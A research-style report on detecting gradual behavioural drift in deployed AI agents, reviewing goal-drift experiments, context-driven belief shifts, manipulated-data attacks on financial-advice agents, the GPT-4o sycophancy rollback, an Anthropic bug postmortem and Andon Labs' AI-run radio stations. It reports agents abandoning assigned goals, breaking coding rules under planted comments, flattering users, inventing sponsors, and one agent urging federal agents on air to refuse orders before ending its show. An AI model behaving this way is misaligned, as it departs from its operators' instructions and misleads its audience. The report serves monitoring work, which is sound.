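$$GD=\max(0,\ \varphi_{\text{baseline}}-\varphi_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the neutral run and 60% in the test scores 0.2. Without the neutral run, an agent that never followed its goal perfectly would seem to have drifted. A separate score for inaction measures how many unsuitable stocks the agent failed to sell, again relative to the neutral run.

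In the adversarial pressure test, the agent received news and emails for 30 simulated quarters that favoured the other goal. A pension fund might complain about poor returns, for example, but no message directly ordered a change of goal. In the goal-switching test, the instructions told the agent to pursue the other goal for 2 to 64 quarters and then return to its main goal. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds.

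| Model | Score under pressure, with profit as the goal and plain instructions | Goal switching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No drift through actions in 240 runs; 0.72 through inaction in the hardest test |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Drift grew with the length of the temporary phase |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Without pressure, mainly a failure to sell old stocks |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after 16 quarters, even without pressure |

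Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst models under pressure but the best in the goal-switching tests. The wording of the instructions explains much of the difference. The instructions behind the pressure scores simply stated the goal, and drift nearly disappeared when Arike and colleagues added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal". They used this stronger wording in every goal-switching test, but most models still drifted.

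Replacing the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length caused much less drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. Emptying the agent's context before it returned to the main goal, while leaving its portfolio intact, stopped drift from increasing with the length of the temporary phase. The agents had apparently been copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. The posting agent could likewise keep writing promotional posts after a fundraising season if a long run of them stays in its context.

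The trading task is a limited test because few real agents face a choice between two opposite goals with constant messages pushing them towards the wrong one. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier version of the study, advised against using the task to compare future models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) confirmed that prediction in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They repeated the pressure test with the stronger instructions on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these models drifted over 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

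The newer models did worse when Menon and colleagues gave them the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning generally identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. When the inherited history included a temporary goal that had lasted a long time, only GPT-5.1 always returned to zero drift. Many of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

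A model's own history can have a similar effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without step-by-step reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as Claude usually did with reasoning turned on. An organisation that responds to drift by correcting only the instructions may therefore see no improvement, because the agent's old posts are still in its context.

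The inherited effect was weaker in a hospital simulation, where agents ordered patients in an emergency queue. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably there after inheriting a history of drift under pressure. The trading result is based on a single drifting history from GPT-4o mini, so the exact ranking of the models may not be reliable.

Pressure can still move newer models when it matches what they already favour. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and put comments in the code that argued against it. One rule required the agents to use a cached login for speed instead of checking each login again. Over a series of tasks with comments urging better security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking this rule to breaking it every time by the ninth task. It rarely drifted from security towards speed. The direction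 differed between models, and Grok Code Fast 1 gave up a privacy rule when comments argued for more useful data. These tests don't show whether any model has a similar leaning towards promotion.

Without deliberate pressure, the strongest current agents can keep to a task for hours. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games, checked for drift in runs of around a thousand model calls. A reviewing model sampled operations from each quarter of a run and judged whether they still served the task. For GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3, between 96% and 100% of the sampled operations did. On large projects, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% towards the end, but nearly all the departures still served the goal and typically reflected work approved later. A baseline that recorded only the original plan would have counted these departures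 as drift.

A game has a specification that the agent can return to, and it is eventually finished. The posting agent has no final product to aim for, and one more promotional post rarely contradicts its instructions. The benchmark is good evidence that current agents don't simply forget what they are doing, but it provides little evidence on whether the mix of acceptable outputs slowly changes.

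### What models read and what they then do

Context that contains no earlier actions to copy can also change a model's output. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after giving them something to discuss or read. They use "belief" to mean only the position a model states or its actions imply.

For discussions, Geng and colleagues used moral dilemmas and questions about safety. Two models debated each other, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. For reading, the researchers used 51 political survey questions and gave the models up to 80,000 words by or about political figures. In a research version, the models searched for material themselves. The team measured behaviour through tasks in which choosing a tool or action implied a position. For example, booking a vegan restaurant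 might imply support for veganism.

The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, followed by the percentage for behaviour.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
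| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

Reading matters more than debate for the posting agent, because it consults sources but nobody argues with it. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, describes Grok 4 as having been "trained" on conservative philosophy before its answers changed, but the experiment only put the texts in the model's context and didn't change its weights. This makes the result more relevant here, since an agent can take in a lot of text without being retrained.

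The models' stated positions and their choices often changed by different amounts. After doing research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its choices. For Grok 4, the figures were 10.8% and 24.7%. Sometimes the stated positions changed more, as they did by a wide margin when GPT-5 was exposed to persuasion. An operator who asks an agent for its views on promotion could therefore miss a change that is visible in its posts. Self-reports appeared more reliable in the trading experiments, where the goals that models stated at the end broadly matched their drift scores.

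The percentages probably include some random variation, because Geng and colleagues did not subtract how much a model's answers change when it is asked the same questions twice with nothing in between. AIhub cites statistical tests as evidence that the shifts are systematic, but the paper's main tests compare models and persuasion techniques with one another, not with this baseline. The direction of the shifts is better evidence of a real effect, because after long reading, the models' stated positions tended to move towards the politics of the texts.

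Geng and colleagues also masked the sentences most relevant to each survey question. With up to 200 sentences masked in conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers on ten selected topics. The general slant of a long text may therefore matter more than its explicit claims. If the same is true of marketing copy, the posting agent's sources would still influence it after every "buy now" was deleted.

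The experiments measured the shifts immediately after the reading or discussion, so nobody knows how long the effects would have lasted. They might disappear at once in an agent that starts each post with an empty context, but could return every day in one that saves notes and old posts.

### Causes that don't require retraining

Training rewards can't directly affect an agent whose weights never change. They can affect it through a model update if the provider trained the new version on users' approval, but that would more likely cause a sudden jump in the share of promotional content than a slow rise.

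An operator could also reproduce part of El and Zou's method without any training, by saving its most-liked posts each week and giving them to the agent as examples. Like rejection fine-tuning, this routine would select the winning texts, but it would put them in the context instead of training the model on them. If discount offers get the most likes, the examples will become more promotional. El and Zou did not test this, and agents do not always respond to approval. Those on Moltbook, for example, did not follow upvotes.

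Competing goals can also cause drift without retraining. A sign-up target, repeated requests from the marketing team or a feed full of vendor announcements could pull the posting agent away from its original purpose. The newer trading results suggest that such pressure has little effect on many models if the instructions are explicit. "About 5 promotional posts in 100" is a more explicit instruction than "mostly informative", but the agent still needs a way to count its recent posts, because it can't keep to a proportion by looking at one post at a time.

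Accumulated context is the most plausible cause of gradual drift in an agent with a fixed model. It requires only that the model keeps receiving the agent's earlier posts or material it has read, and it can preserve the effects of other causes after those causes have ended. For example, a temporary sales campaign might fill the agent's memory with promotional posts, which the agent might keep imitating after the campaign ends. Replacing the model might not help, since several of the stronger models Menon and colleagues tested continued the drift of a weaker one.

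The operator can test for this by running the probe set twice, once with the agent's memory from launch and once with its current memory, much as Arike and colleagues emptied their agents' context. It is much less clear how quickly the two sets of answers would diverge. The trading agents worked through at most 74 simulated quarters, and Geng and colleagues' longest discussions lasted ten rounds, whereas an agent that posts 100 times a week writes 5,200 posts in a year.

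## Why ordinary checks and human reviewers miss gradual drift

Most organisations already check their AI agents in some way. The organisation in the example might give every post a quality score, ask an editor to read a few posts a week, and test each new version of the agent before it goes live. The share of promotional posts could still triple without any of these checks detecting it. The score may measure qualities that promotional and ordinary posts have in common, the editor may get used to the change, and the tests may not cover promotion.

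### Scores that measure something else

Suppose a judge model scores posts from 0 to 10 for accuracy and clarity. Ordinary posts average 8.2 and promotional posts average 8.1. If the promotional share rises by Δ*p*, the overall average changes by

$$\Delta\bar s=\Delta p\,(\bar s_{\text{promotional}}-\bar s_{\text{ordinary}})$$

A rise from 5% to 15% therefore lowers the average by 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 points, too little for anyone to notice. The judge's scores are correct, because the promotional posts are accurate and clear. If the organisation tracked sign-ups instead, its main metric would probably improve.

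In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of blindness in agents that give financial advice. They replayed 23-turn conversations with ten users. In every turn, the agent could look up market data and news before recommending three to five stocks. They ran each conversation twice, once with correct data and once with data manipulated to make risky stocks look safe and safe ones look risky. They tested seven models, and a later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock* (2026), covers eight.

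With manipulated data, the eight models recommended at least one stock too risky for the user in 65% to 99% of turns, yet the usual quality score barely changed. That score was NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a standard measure for ranked lists:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_k\frac{rel(k)}{\log_2(k+1)},\qquad \text{NDCG}=\frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible list}}$$

Here *rel*(*k*) is the relevance grade of the stock in place *k*, and stocks lower on the list count for less. The grades came from an expert ranking that was the same for every user. Amazon and the telephone company Verizon had similar grades, so replacing Verizon with the riskier Amazon barely changed the score, even for someone who wanted low risk.

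Wu and colleagues then tried a safety-weighted version, which sets the grade to 0 for any stock above the user's risk limit. If the three stocks on a list have grades of 3, 3 and 2, their DCG is 3 + 1.9 + 1 = 5.9. If the first stock is too risky for the user, the safety-weighted DCG is only 0 + 1.9 + 1 = 2.9. The table gives the average scores for the seven models.

| Model | NDCG, correct data | NDCG, manipulated data | Safety-weighted, correct data | Safety-weighted, manipulated data |
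|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.692 | 0.700 | 0.384 | 0.305 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.654 | 0.632 | 0.278 | 0.272 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.651 | 0.707 | 0.383 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.443 | 0.333 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.723 | 0.467 | 0.290 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.298 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.508 | 0.335 |

The ordinary score rose for four of the seven models, while the safety-weighted score fell for all seven. Wu and colleagues put the fall at 26% to 49%, but their calculation leaves out turns that scored 0 in the clean run and so could not get worse. The averages in the table give a fall of 2% to 43%. A third score, which blended the experts' views on returns and safety to suit each user, barely changed, even though it gave some weight to safety.

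Without the clean run as a baseline, the results would be badly misleading. Even with correct data, the seven models made an unsuitable recommendation in 46% to 78% of turns. There were only ten stocks to choose from, and one risky stock made the whole turn count as unsuitable. With manipulated data, Wu and colleagues found rates of 65% to 93% for the same models, so the manipulation explains only part of those rates. They also repeated clean runs to measure the noise floor. Models they ran on their own machines gave identical recommendations each time. Models they reached through a provider's service varied between clean runs, but differed more between clean and manipulated runs.

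In 69 of the 70 combinations of user and model, the first unsuitable recommendation came in the first turn, so this was not gradual drift. But NDCG missed the change because of what the metric measures, so spreading the same change over a year would not have made it easier to detect with NDCG.

Asking the agents to check their own advice didn't help, because they checked it against the same manipulated data. *Sell Me This Stock* recommends a suitability check based on a source the agent can't influence. For the posting agent, the launch record is such a source, as long as the agent can't edit it.

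Checks on single items have a similar weakness, because documents can each be ordinary and still form a one-sided set, as Usman (2026) points out in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*. Usman's test gives an agent five documents, then a mirrored set of five, and measures how far six of its decisions differ between the two sets. An operator could use this method to find out how strongly the posting agent reacts to a feed full of vendor announcements that would each pass inspection.

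### Reviewers who get used to the change

A human editor could in principle notice what a score misses, but an editor who reads only a few posts is unlikely to notice a change in the mix of posts. Suppose the editor reads ten random posts a week. If 5% of all posts are promotional, the editor will see two or fewer promotional posts in 99% of weeks. If the share triples to 15%, the editor will still see two or fewer in 82% of weeks, so most weeks will look like ones the editor has seen before.

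Reading more posts helps only if the editor remembers what the feed used to look like. An editor who compares this week's posts with those of the past month will see only a small gap, as in a control chart with a rolling reference, because the reference drifts along with the posts. A new editor who joins in month eight has no memory of the launch and will learn what is normal from posts that have already drifted.

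Many people would also expect reviewers to tolerate a slow decline more readily than a sudden one. Four experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) appeared to show this, but Bazerman has since disowned the paper.

Participants looked at photographs of jars holding about $10 in pennies. Over 16 rounds, they approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the amount. Each time they approved one, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. In the abrupt condition, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. In the gradual condition, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. Both groups saw identical estimates from then on, so any difference in approval had to come from the earlier rounds.

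In most of the experiments, participants had a financial reason to approve inflated estimates. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but the computer checked one approval in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate earned them 56 cents, against an expected fine of 50 cents. The table shows how often participants approved the inflated estimates. The figures for the second experiment cover only rounds 11 and 12.

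| Experiment | Participants | How reviewers earned money | Approval after gradual rise | Approval after abrupt rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Approving estimates, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Approving estimates, with a risk of a fine | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | Approving estimates, with a risk of a fine | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
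| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

In the second experiment, participants then made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise estimated $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group. This suggests that the rise had shifted their sense of the true amount, although by much less than the full $4.

These results would matter a great deal for reviewing AI agents if they were reliable. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website on the data behind Gino's joint papers, Bazerman wrote that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original result. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. The agreement between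 the four experiments therefore adds little evidence that the results are reliable.

One failed replication leaves open whether people notice gradual and sudden changes equally well. Other research on the "slippery slope" doesn't settle it either. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues in which getting away with minor infractions made it easier for people to justify larger ones. Those experiments concerned people's own behaviour, whereas an editor is judging someone else's.

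Even if the penny-jar result is reliable, it would apply only partly to the posting agent. In the experiments, the individual estimates got worse until each one was 40% too high. When the agent's share of promotional posts rises, each post can be as acceptable as those at launch, so an editor who judged each post perfectly would still approve them all. The experiments would be more relevant to a slow change in tone, where ordinary posts become a little warmer about the organisation's courses every month.

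### Graders who revise the rule

There is better evidence, though from a small study, that people change their criteria while they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners use software that helps people write automatic tests for a language model's output. The supplied task was to extract the names of entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the software searched for tests whose results matched their marks.

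Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model was producing. Two participants, for example, had a rule that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output with an exception, but after seeing how often exceptions occurred, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

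All this happened within sessions of 45 to 75 minutes, with a fixed set of outputs for each version of the prompt, so the change was in the graders. But the study had no comparison group and did not measure how much the revisions altered the grades. It also doesn't show that graders' criteria keep shifting in one direction for months.

Some revision of the criteria is useful. One participant said of a borderline case, "I think it's hard to know until you see it", and both participants who graded outputs before choosing criteria found that order helpful. Editors should therefore use a trial batch of posts to settle the labelling rule before the organisation records the baseline.

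An unrecorded change in how editors apply a rule can hide drift almost completely. Suppose the promotional share of posts doubles from 5% to 10%, and four in ten of the promotional posts end with a soft invitation such as "why not join us in September?" At launch, the editors counted these posts as promotional. After seeing hundreds of them, they come to regard the invitation as a friendly way to finish a post and stop counting them. They now record a promotional share of 6%, even though the written rule hasn't changed.

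Relabelling the launch posts can reveal this, just as rescoring them reveals a change in a judge model. The organisation should first remove the dates and mix in recent posts. The batch should include all 20 promotional posts from the launch sample, because 50 posts drawn at random would contain only two or three. Editors may be able to tell how old some posts are from the courses mentioned, so the test isn't fully blind, but it is much better than relying on each month's labels.

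### Launch tests that leave out a trait

Testing a new version before release can catch a change only if someone has thought to test for it. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

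OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of everyone else. Users seemed to like the new version, based on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for the model discouraged such behaviour.

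Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user ratings were a poor safeguard because the update had added the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users can prefer an agreeable answer when they see it, so an A/B test based on their approval would tend to favour sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The posting agent's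 operator would make the same mistake by using likes both to choose example posts and to judge whether the agent was still doing well.

Users noticed the flattering tone quickly. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it had identified the problem through monitoring that included user feedback. It changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also reports that OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained.

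OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. These changes are sensible, but a sycophancy test covers only the fault that OpenAI now knows about. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations will not catch everything.

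This was a sudden change, and users could compare the new answers with those they had received a few days earlier. A gradual change might have been harder to stop. Suppose a company introduces the same amount of flattery through 20 small updates and tests each one against the version before it. Users may slightly prefer the newer version every time, so all 20 updates pass. Only a comparison with the original version would show the total change.

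The testers' vague unease could also have been more useful. If an editor says the posting agent has started to sound like a salesperson, the organisation can spend an afternoon checking that impression against the launch record, rather than simply accepting or dismissing it.

### Faults that look like normal variation

A company can also test for the right quality and still miss a decline because its tests are too noisy or run in the wrong place. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs that made some of its Claude models' answers worse during August and early September. The bugs were in the systems that ran the models, and Anthropic had not deliberately changed the models themselves.

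The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic on 29 August made the problem much worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour on 31 August. A second bug, from 25 August, sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions or caused obvious errors in code. The third bug exposed a fault in a compiler (software that translates programs into machine instructions) that could make a model overlook the most likely next word.

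Users began reporting poor answers in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Most users were still getting normal answers, and the bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

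Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. The company gives two reasons: Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and Anthropic relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A small fault is hard to detect with a noisy test. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 500 test questions correctly, and a bug affects 0.8% of requests. The bug will reach about four of the questions. Even if it makes all four answers wrong, the score will fall by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the standard error of about 1.8 points.

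The same fault was much more visible to some users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during the incident. An average across all requests didn't show that the bad answers came in runs. An operator should therefore look at results by user, topic and channel as well as overall. The posting agent's promotional share might stay at 5% across all subjects while its posts about adult education become almost entirely promotional.

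Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and withdrew the other faulty changes between 2 and 12 September. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the case as closed on 17 September. The company said it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would continuously evaluate quality on the systems that serve real users. Evaluating live systems matters for any operator who tests only a separate copy of an agent. Anthropic also promised better tools for investigating feedback, because its privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported.

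These bugs also began on particular dates, so the case is not an example of slow drift. The first bug's growth from 0.8% to 16% came closest, but most of it followed a single change. The incident is still useful evidence about detection, because a small decline continued for weeks at a company with far more testing than most users of AI agents could afford.

### Whether users will complain anyway

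An organisation might reasonably decide that it doesn't need a baseline because its readers will complain if the agent gets worse. Both companies' accounts partly support this. User feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem within two days of the full release, and user reports led Anthropic to bugs that its own tests had missed.

Complaints work best when one output is enough to show the fault. A person who asks a question in English and gets a Thai word in the answer can see the error and send the evidence. Complaints also work when a sudden change affects many people who remember the previous version, as it did with GPT-4o. A gradual rise in promotion is harder to catch this way because each post is acceptable, most readers see only some of the posts, and hardly anyone can say what share of posts was promotional last spring. The person who handles a complaint will probably look at the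 one post, find that it follows the rules, and close the case.

Readers who dislike promotion may also leave. Suppose 1,000 of an agent's readers dislike it, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of complaining about a given promotional post. If the agent publishes 5 such posts a week, the organisation receives about 5 complaints a week. If the agent publishes 15 but 700 of these readers have unfollowed the account, it receives about 4.5. Complaints have fallen slightly while promotion has tripled. The rate of likes on promotional posts might even rise, because the remaining readers mind promotion least.

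Complaints are more useful if the organisation treats them as measurements. It can record their subject and compare the number of complaints and unfollows with the launch period, adjusting the complaints for audience size. It should also keep the complaints next to the log of changes to the agent, since Anthropic had no clear way to connect reports with its recent changes. If the drift comes from accumulated memory, however, the log may contain no relevant change, and someone will have to go back to the posts and count.

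## Six months of radio stations run by AI agents

From December 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that lets AI agents run real businesses and publishes what goes wrong, had four agents each run an internet radio station around the clock. It counted what they produced over several months and published *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) on 13 May, about five months into the run. These agents resemble the posting agent more than the trading agents did, because they addressed the public all day without anyone approving what they wrote.

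Each station ran on one company's models. Anthropic's Claude ran Thinking Frequencies, OpenAI's GPT ran OpenAIR, Google's Gemini ran Backlink Broadcast and xAI's Grok ran Grok and Roll Radio. Every agent started with $20 and the same prompt, "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit". Each was also told in the prompt that, as far as it knew, it would broadcast forever. The agents bought songs, planned programmes, wrote the commentary between songs, replied to listeners on X and managed their own money. For the first months they ran in a simple loop of choosing a song, queuing it, writing commentary and checking X.

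### How the broadcasts changed

Gemini began well, with warm, conversational introductions to songs such as "Here Comes the Sun". Four days after launch, it was pairing mass tragedies with ironic songs. It matched the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, with Pitbull and Kesha's "Timber", and its written reasoning shows that it did so deliberately. It then began using corporate jargon such as "structural recalibration". The catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" first appeared on 6 January and rose to 80 uses a day by 10 January and 229 a day by 14 January, or about one every six minutes. By February, the commentary rotated through eight show names according to the time of day, always with the same paragraph structure and sign-off. About 99% of the commentary followed this template for 84 days.

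Claude's vocabulary changed twice. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes a spiritual phase in December, when Claude's use of "eternal" rose from 98 to 1,251 times a day. In January, after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, the station took up the case, and "accountability" rose from 21 to 6,383. Claude spent the rest of its money on songs such as Bob Marley's "Get Up, Stand Up" and presented Katy Perry's "Roar" as a song about protest. The day before a large strike in Minneapolis, it told federal agents on air that they still had time to refuse orders. On 4 March it announced that nobody needed the show and that the broadcast was over. Andon Labs tried automatic messages of encouragement, but Claude treated them as orders from an authority and became more defiant.

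In Andon Labs' view, GPT was the only station where nothing went wrong. It mentioned real political entities 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in a day, while every other station passed 100 on several days. Even so, its median broadcast shrank from about 700 characters to under 100 when it gained web search.

Grok often failed to separate its reasoning from its speech. Typesetting code leaked into the broadcasts, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". For 84 days the station reported 56 degrees and clear skies about every three minutes, or some 40,000 times in total. After the station switched to Grok 4.3 in May, only about 3% of the agent's 5,404 messages contained any speech, although Andon Labs thought that speech sounded more human than ever.

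### Real and invented sponsors

The stations carried very little advertising at first, though growth would have been unsurprising because all four agents had instructions to make money. Gemini sold a startup one month of on-air advertising for $45 and for a while read the startup's message in every broadcast. Barrett Media's *Andon Labs Experiment AI Agents Aren't Ready for Radio* (2026) describes this as the only real sponsorship and puts the four stations' combined revenue at a few hundred dollars. Grok boasted on air of "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors" that did not exist.

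A baseline would certainly have flagged Gemini's advertisement, because the promotional share went to 100% while the agent read it every time. But the baseline couldn't have shown whether that was wrong. The agent's instructions were to make a profit, and it had a paying customer. Somebody would have had to check what the startup had bought and decide how much advertising listeners should put up with. A month's campaign is also temporary, so it would count as drift only if the agent kept reading the message after the month ended.

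Grok's case is worse, and the promotional share might have missed it. Boasts about a sponsor would score 0 under the rule in the sample record because they don't ask anyone to buy, join or sign up. A broader rule that counted every mention of a sponsor wouldn't distinguish Grok's invented sponsors from Gemini's real one. Comparing the sponsors named on air with the payments in the station's accounts would be more useful, and it needs no baseline.

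Even that check would have missed a later episode, because the payment was real. Shimabukuro (2026), in a summary written with ChatGPT's help, describes the follow-up that Andon Labs published on 7 July, after the stations had opened to the public. A listener paid one dollar to Grok, which treated the listener as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times, at less than a cent per mention. An operator would have caught this by recording the price per mention or limiting the number of mentions per sponsor.

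The stations' revenue had reached about $5,700 by then, of which Claude's station earned $2,662 and Gemini's $1,948. The agents mostly spent it on more songs. They could have bought advertising or emailed potential sponsors, but according to Shimabukuro they settled into buying music, talking and reacting. A standing instruction to make a profit doesn't seem to have been enough to make them sell steadily. This is only weak evidence about the posting agent, since Andon Labs counted words, templates and lengths, and those counts could fail to show a slow rise in promotion.

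### Replacement or drift

Andon Labs changed the models during the run, which explains some of the shifts. Comparing the dates of the shifts with the dates of the model changes separates these from the rest.

| Station and date | Change in the broadcasts | Known change to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, about 14 December | Tragedies paired with ironic songs | None since launch on 10 December |
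| Gemini, from 17 December | Corporate jargon | Gemini 3 Flash replaced Gemini 3 Pro on 17 December |
| Gemini, 6 to 14 January | Catchphrase goes from first use to 229 a day | None; Gemini 3 Flash ran until 28 April |
| Gemini, from February | One template in about 99% of commentary | None until 28 April |
| Claude, December | "Eternal" rises about thirteenfold | None known; Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude, January | "Accountability" rises about 300-fold | None known, but a major news event |
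| Claude, April | More stable broadcasts | Claude Opus 4.7 replaced Haiku 4.5 |
| GPT | Median broadcast falls below 100 characters | The agent gained web search |
| Grok, May | Speech in only about 3% of messages | Grok 4.3 replaced an earlier model |

The catchphrase is the best evidence of drift within a single model. It appeared 20 days after the change to Gemini 3 Flash and reached 229 uses a day eight days later. The new model may well have been more prone to jargon, but the change alone would not explain why the phrase took nearly three weeks to appear and then multiplied. Audience feedback is an unlikely cause because the stations had almost no listeners before May. The timing fits better with accumulated context, in which each sign-off served as an example for the next, but nobody tested this explanation.

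These changes were all fast compared with those in the posting agent, whose promotional share takes a year to triple. Anyone who tuned in on 5 January and again on 14 January would have heard the difference. Gemini's commentary narrowed to one template more gradually, between mid-January and February.

The later replacements are hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro took over on 30 April with a history full of catchphrases, so its first broadcasts may have reflected the old model's habits as well as its own. Menon and colleagues found similar inherited drift. Andon Labs could have separated the two influences by starting a second station with the new model and an empty history.

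Even careful readers can lose track of which model did what. The Decoder attributes the warm first week and the cyclone broadcast to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Andon Labs' table of dates shows that this model did not run the station until more than four months later.

### What a baseline would have caught

If Andon Labs had followed Amazon's advice to record normal behaviour for two to four weeks, a two-week baseline starting on 10 December would have covered one week of each Gemini model. A four-week baseline would have included only about four days of the warm host that everyone liked, followed by tragedies and jargon. The average over those four weeks would not have matched any version of the station that anyone wanted, so a written statement of the intended style would have been at least as important as the measurements.

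The catchphrase would still have been detectable from the same record. If the station spoke 230 times a day, it made about 6,200 broadcasts without the phrase in the 27 days before 6 January. When something never occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 0.05%. If no broadcast used the phrase more than once, the 80 uses on 10 January would be a rate of about 35%.

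The difficulty is that nobody could have put "Stay in the manifest" on a list of things to watch in December. A measure of repetition avoids this problem because it doesn't name a phrase. For every sequence of four words, the operator calculates the fraction of the day's broadcasts that contain it, and records the highest:

$$R_t=\max_g\frac{\text{broadcasts on day }t\text{ that contain phrase }g}{\text{all broadcasts on day }t}$$

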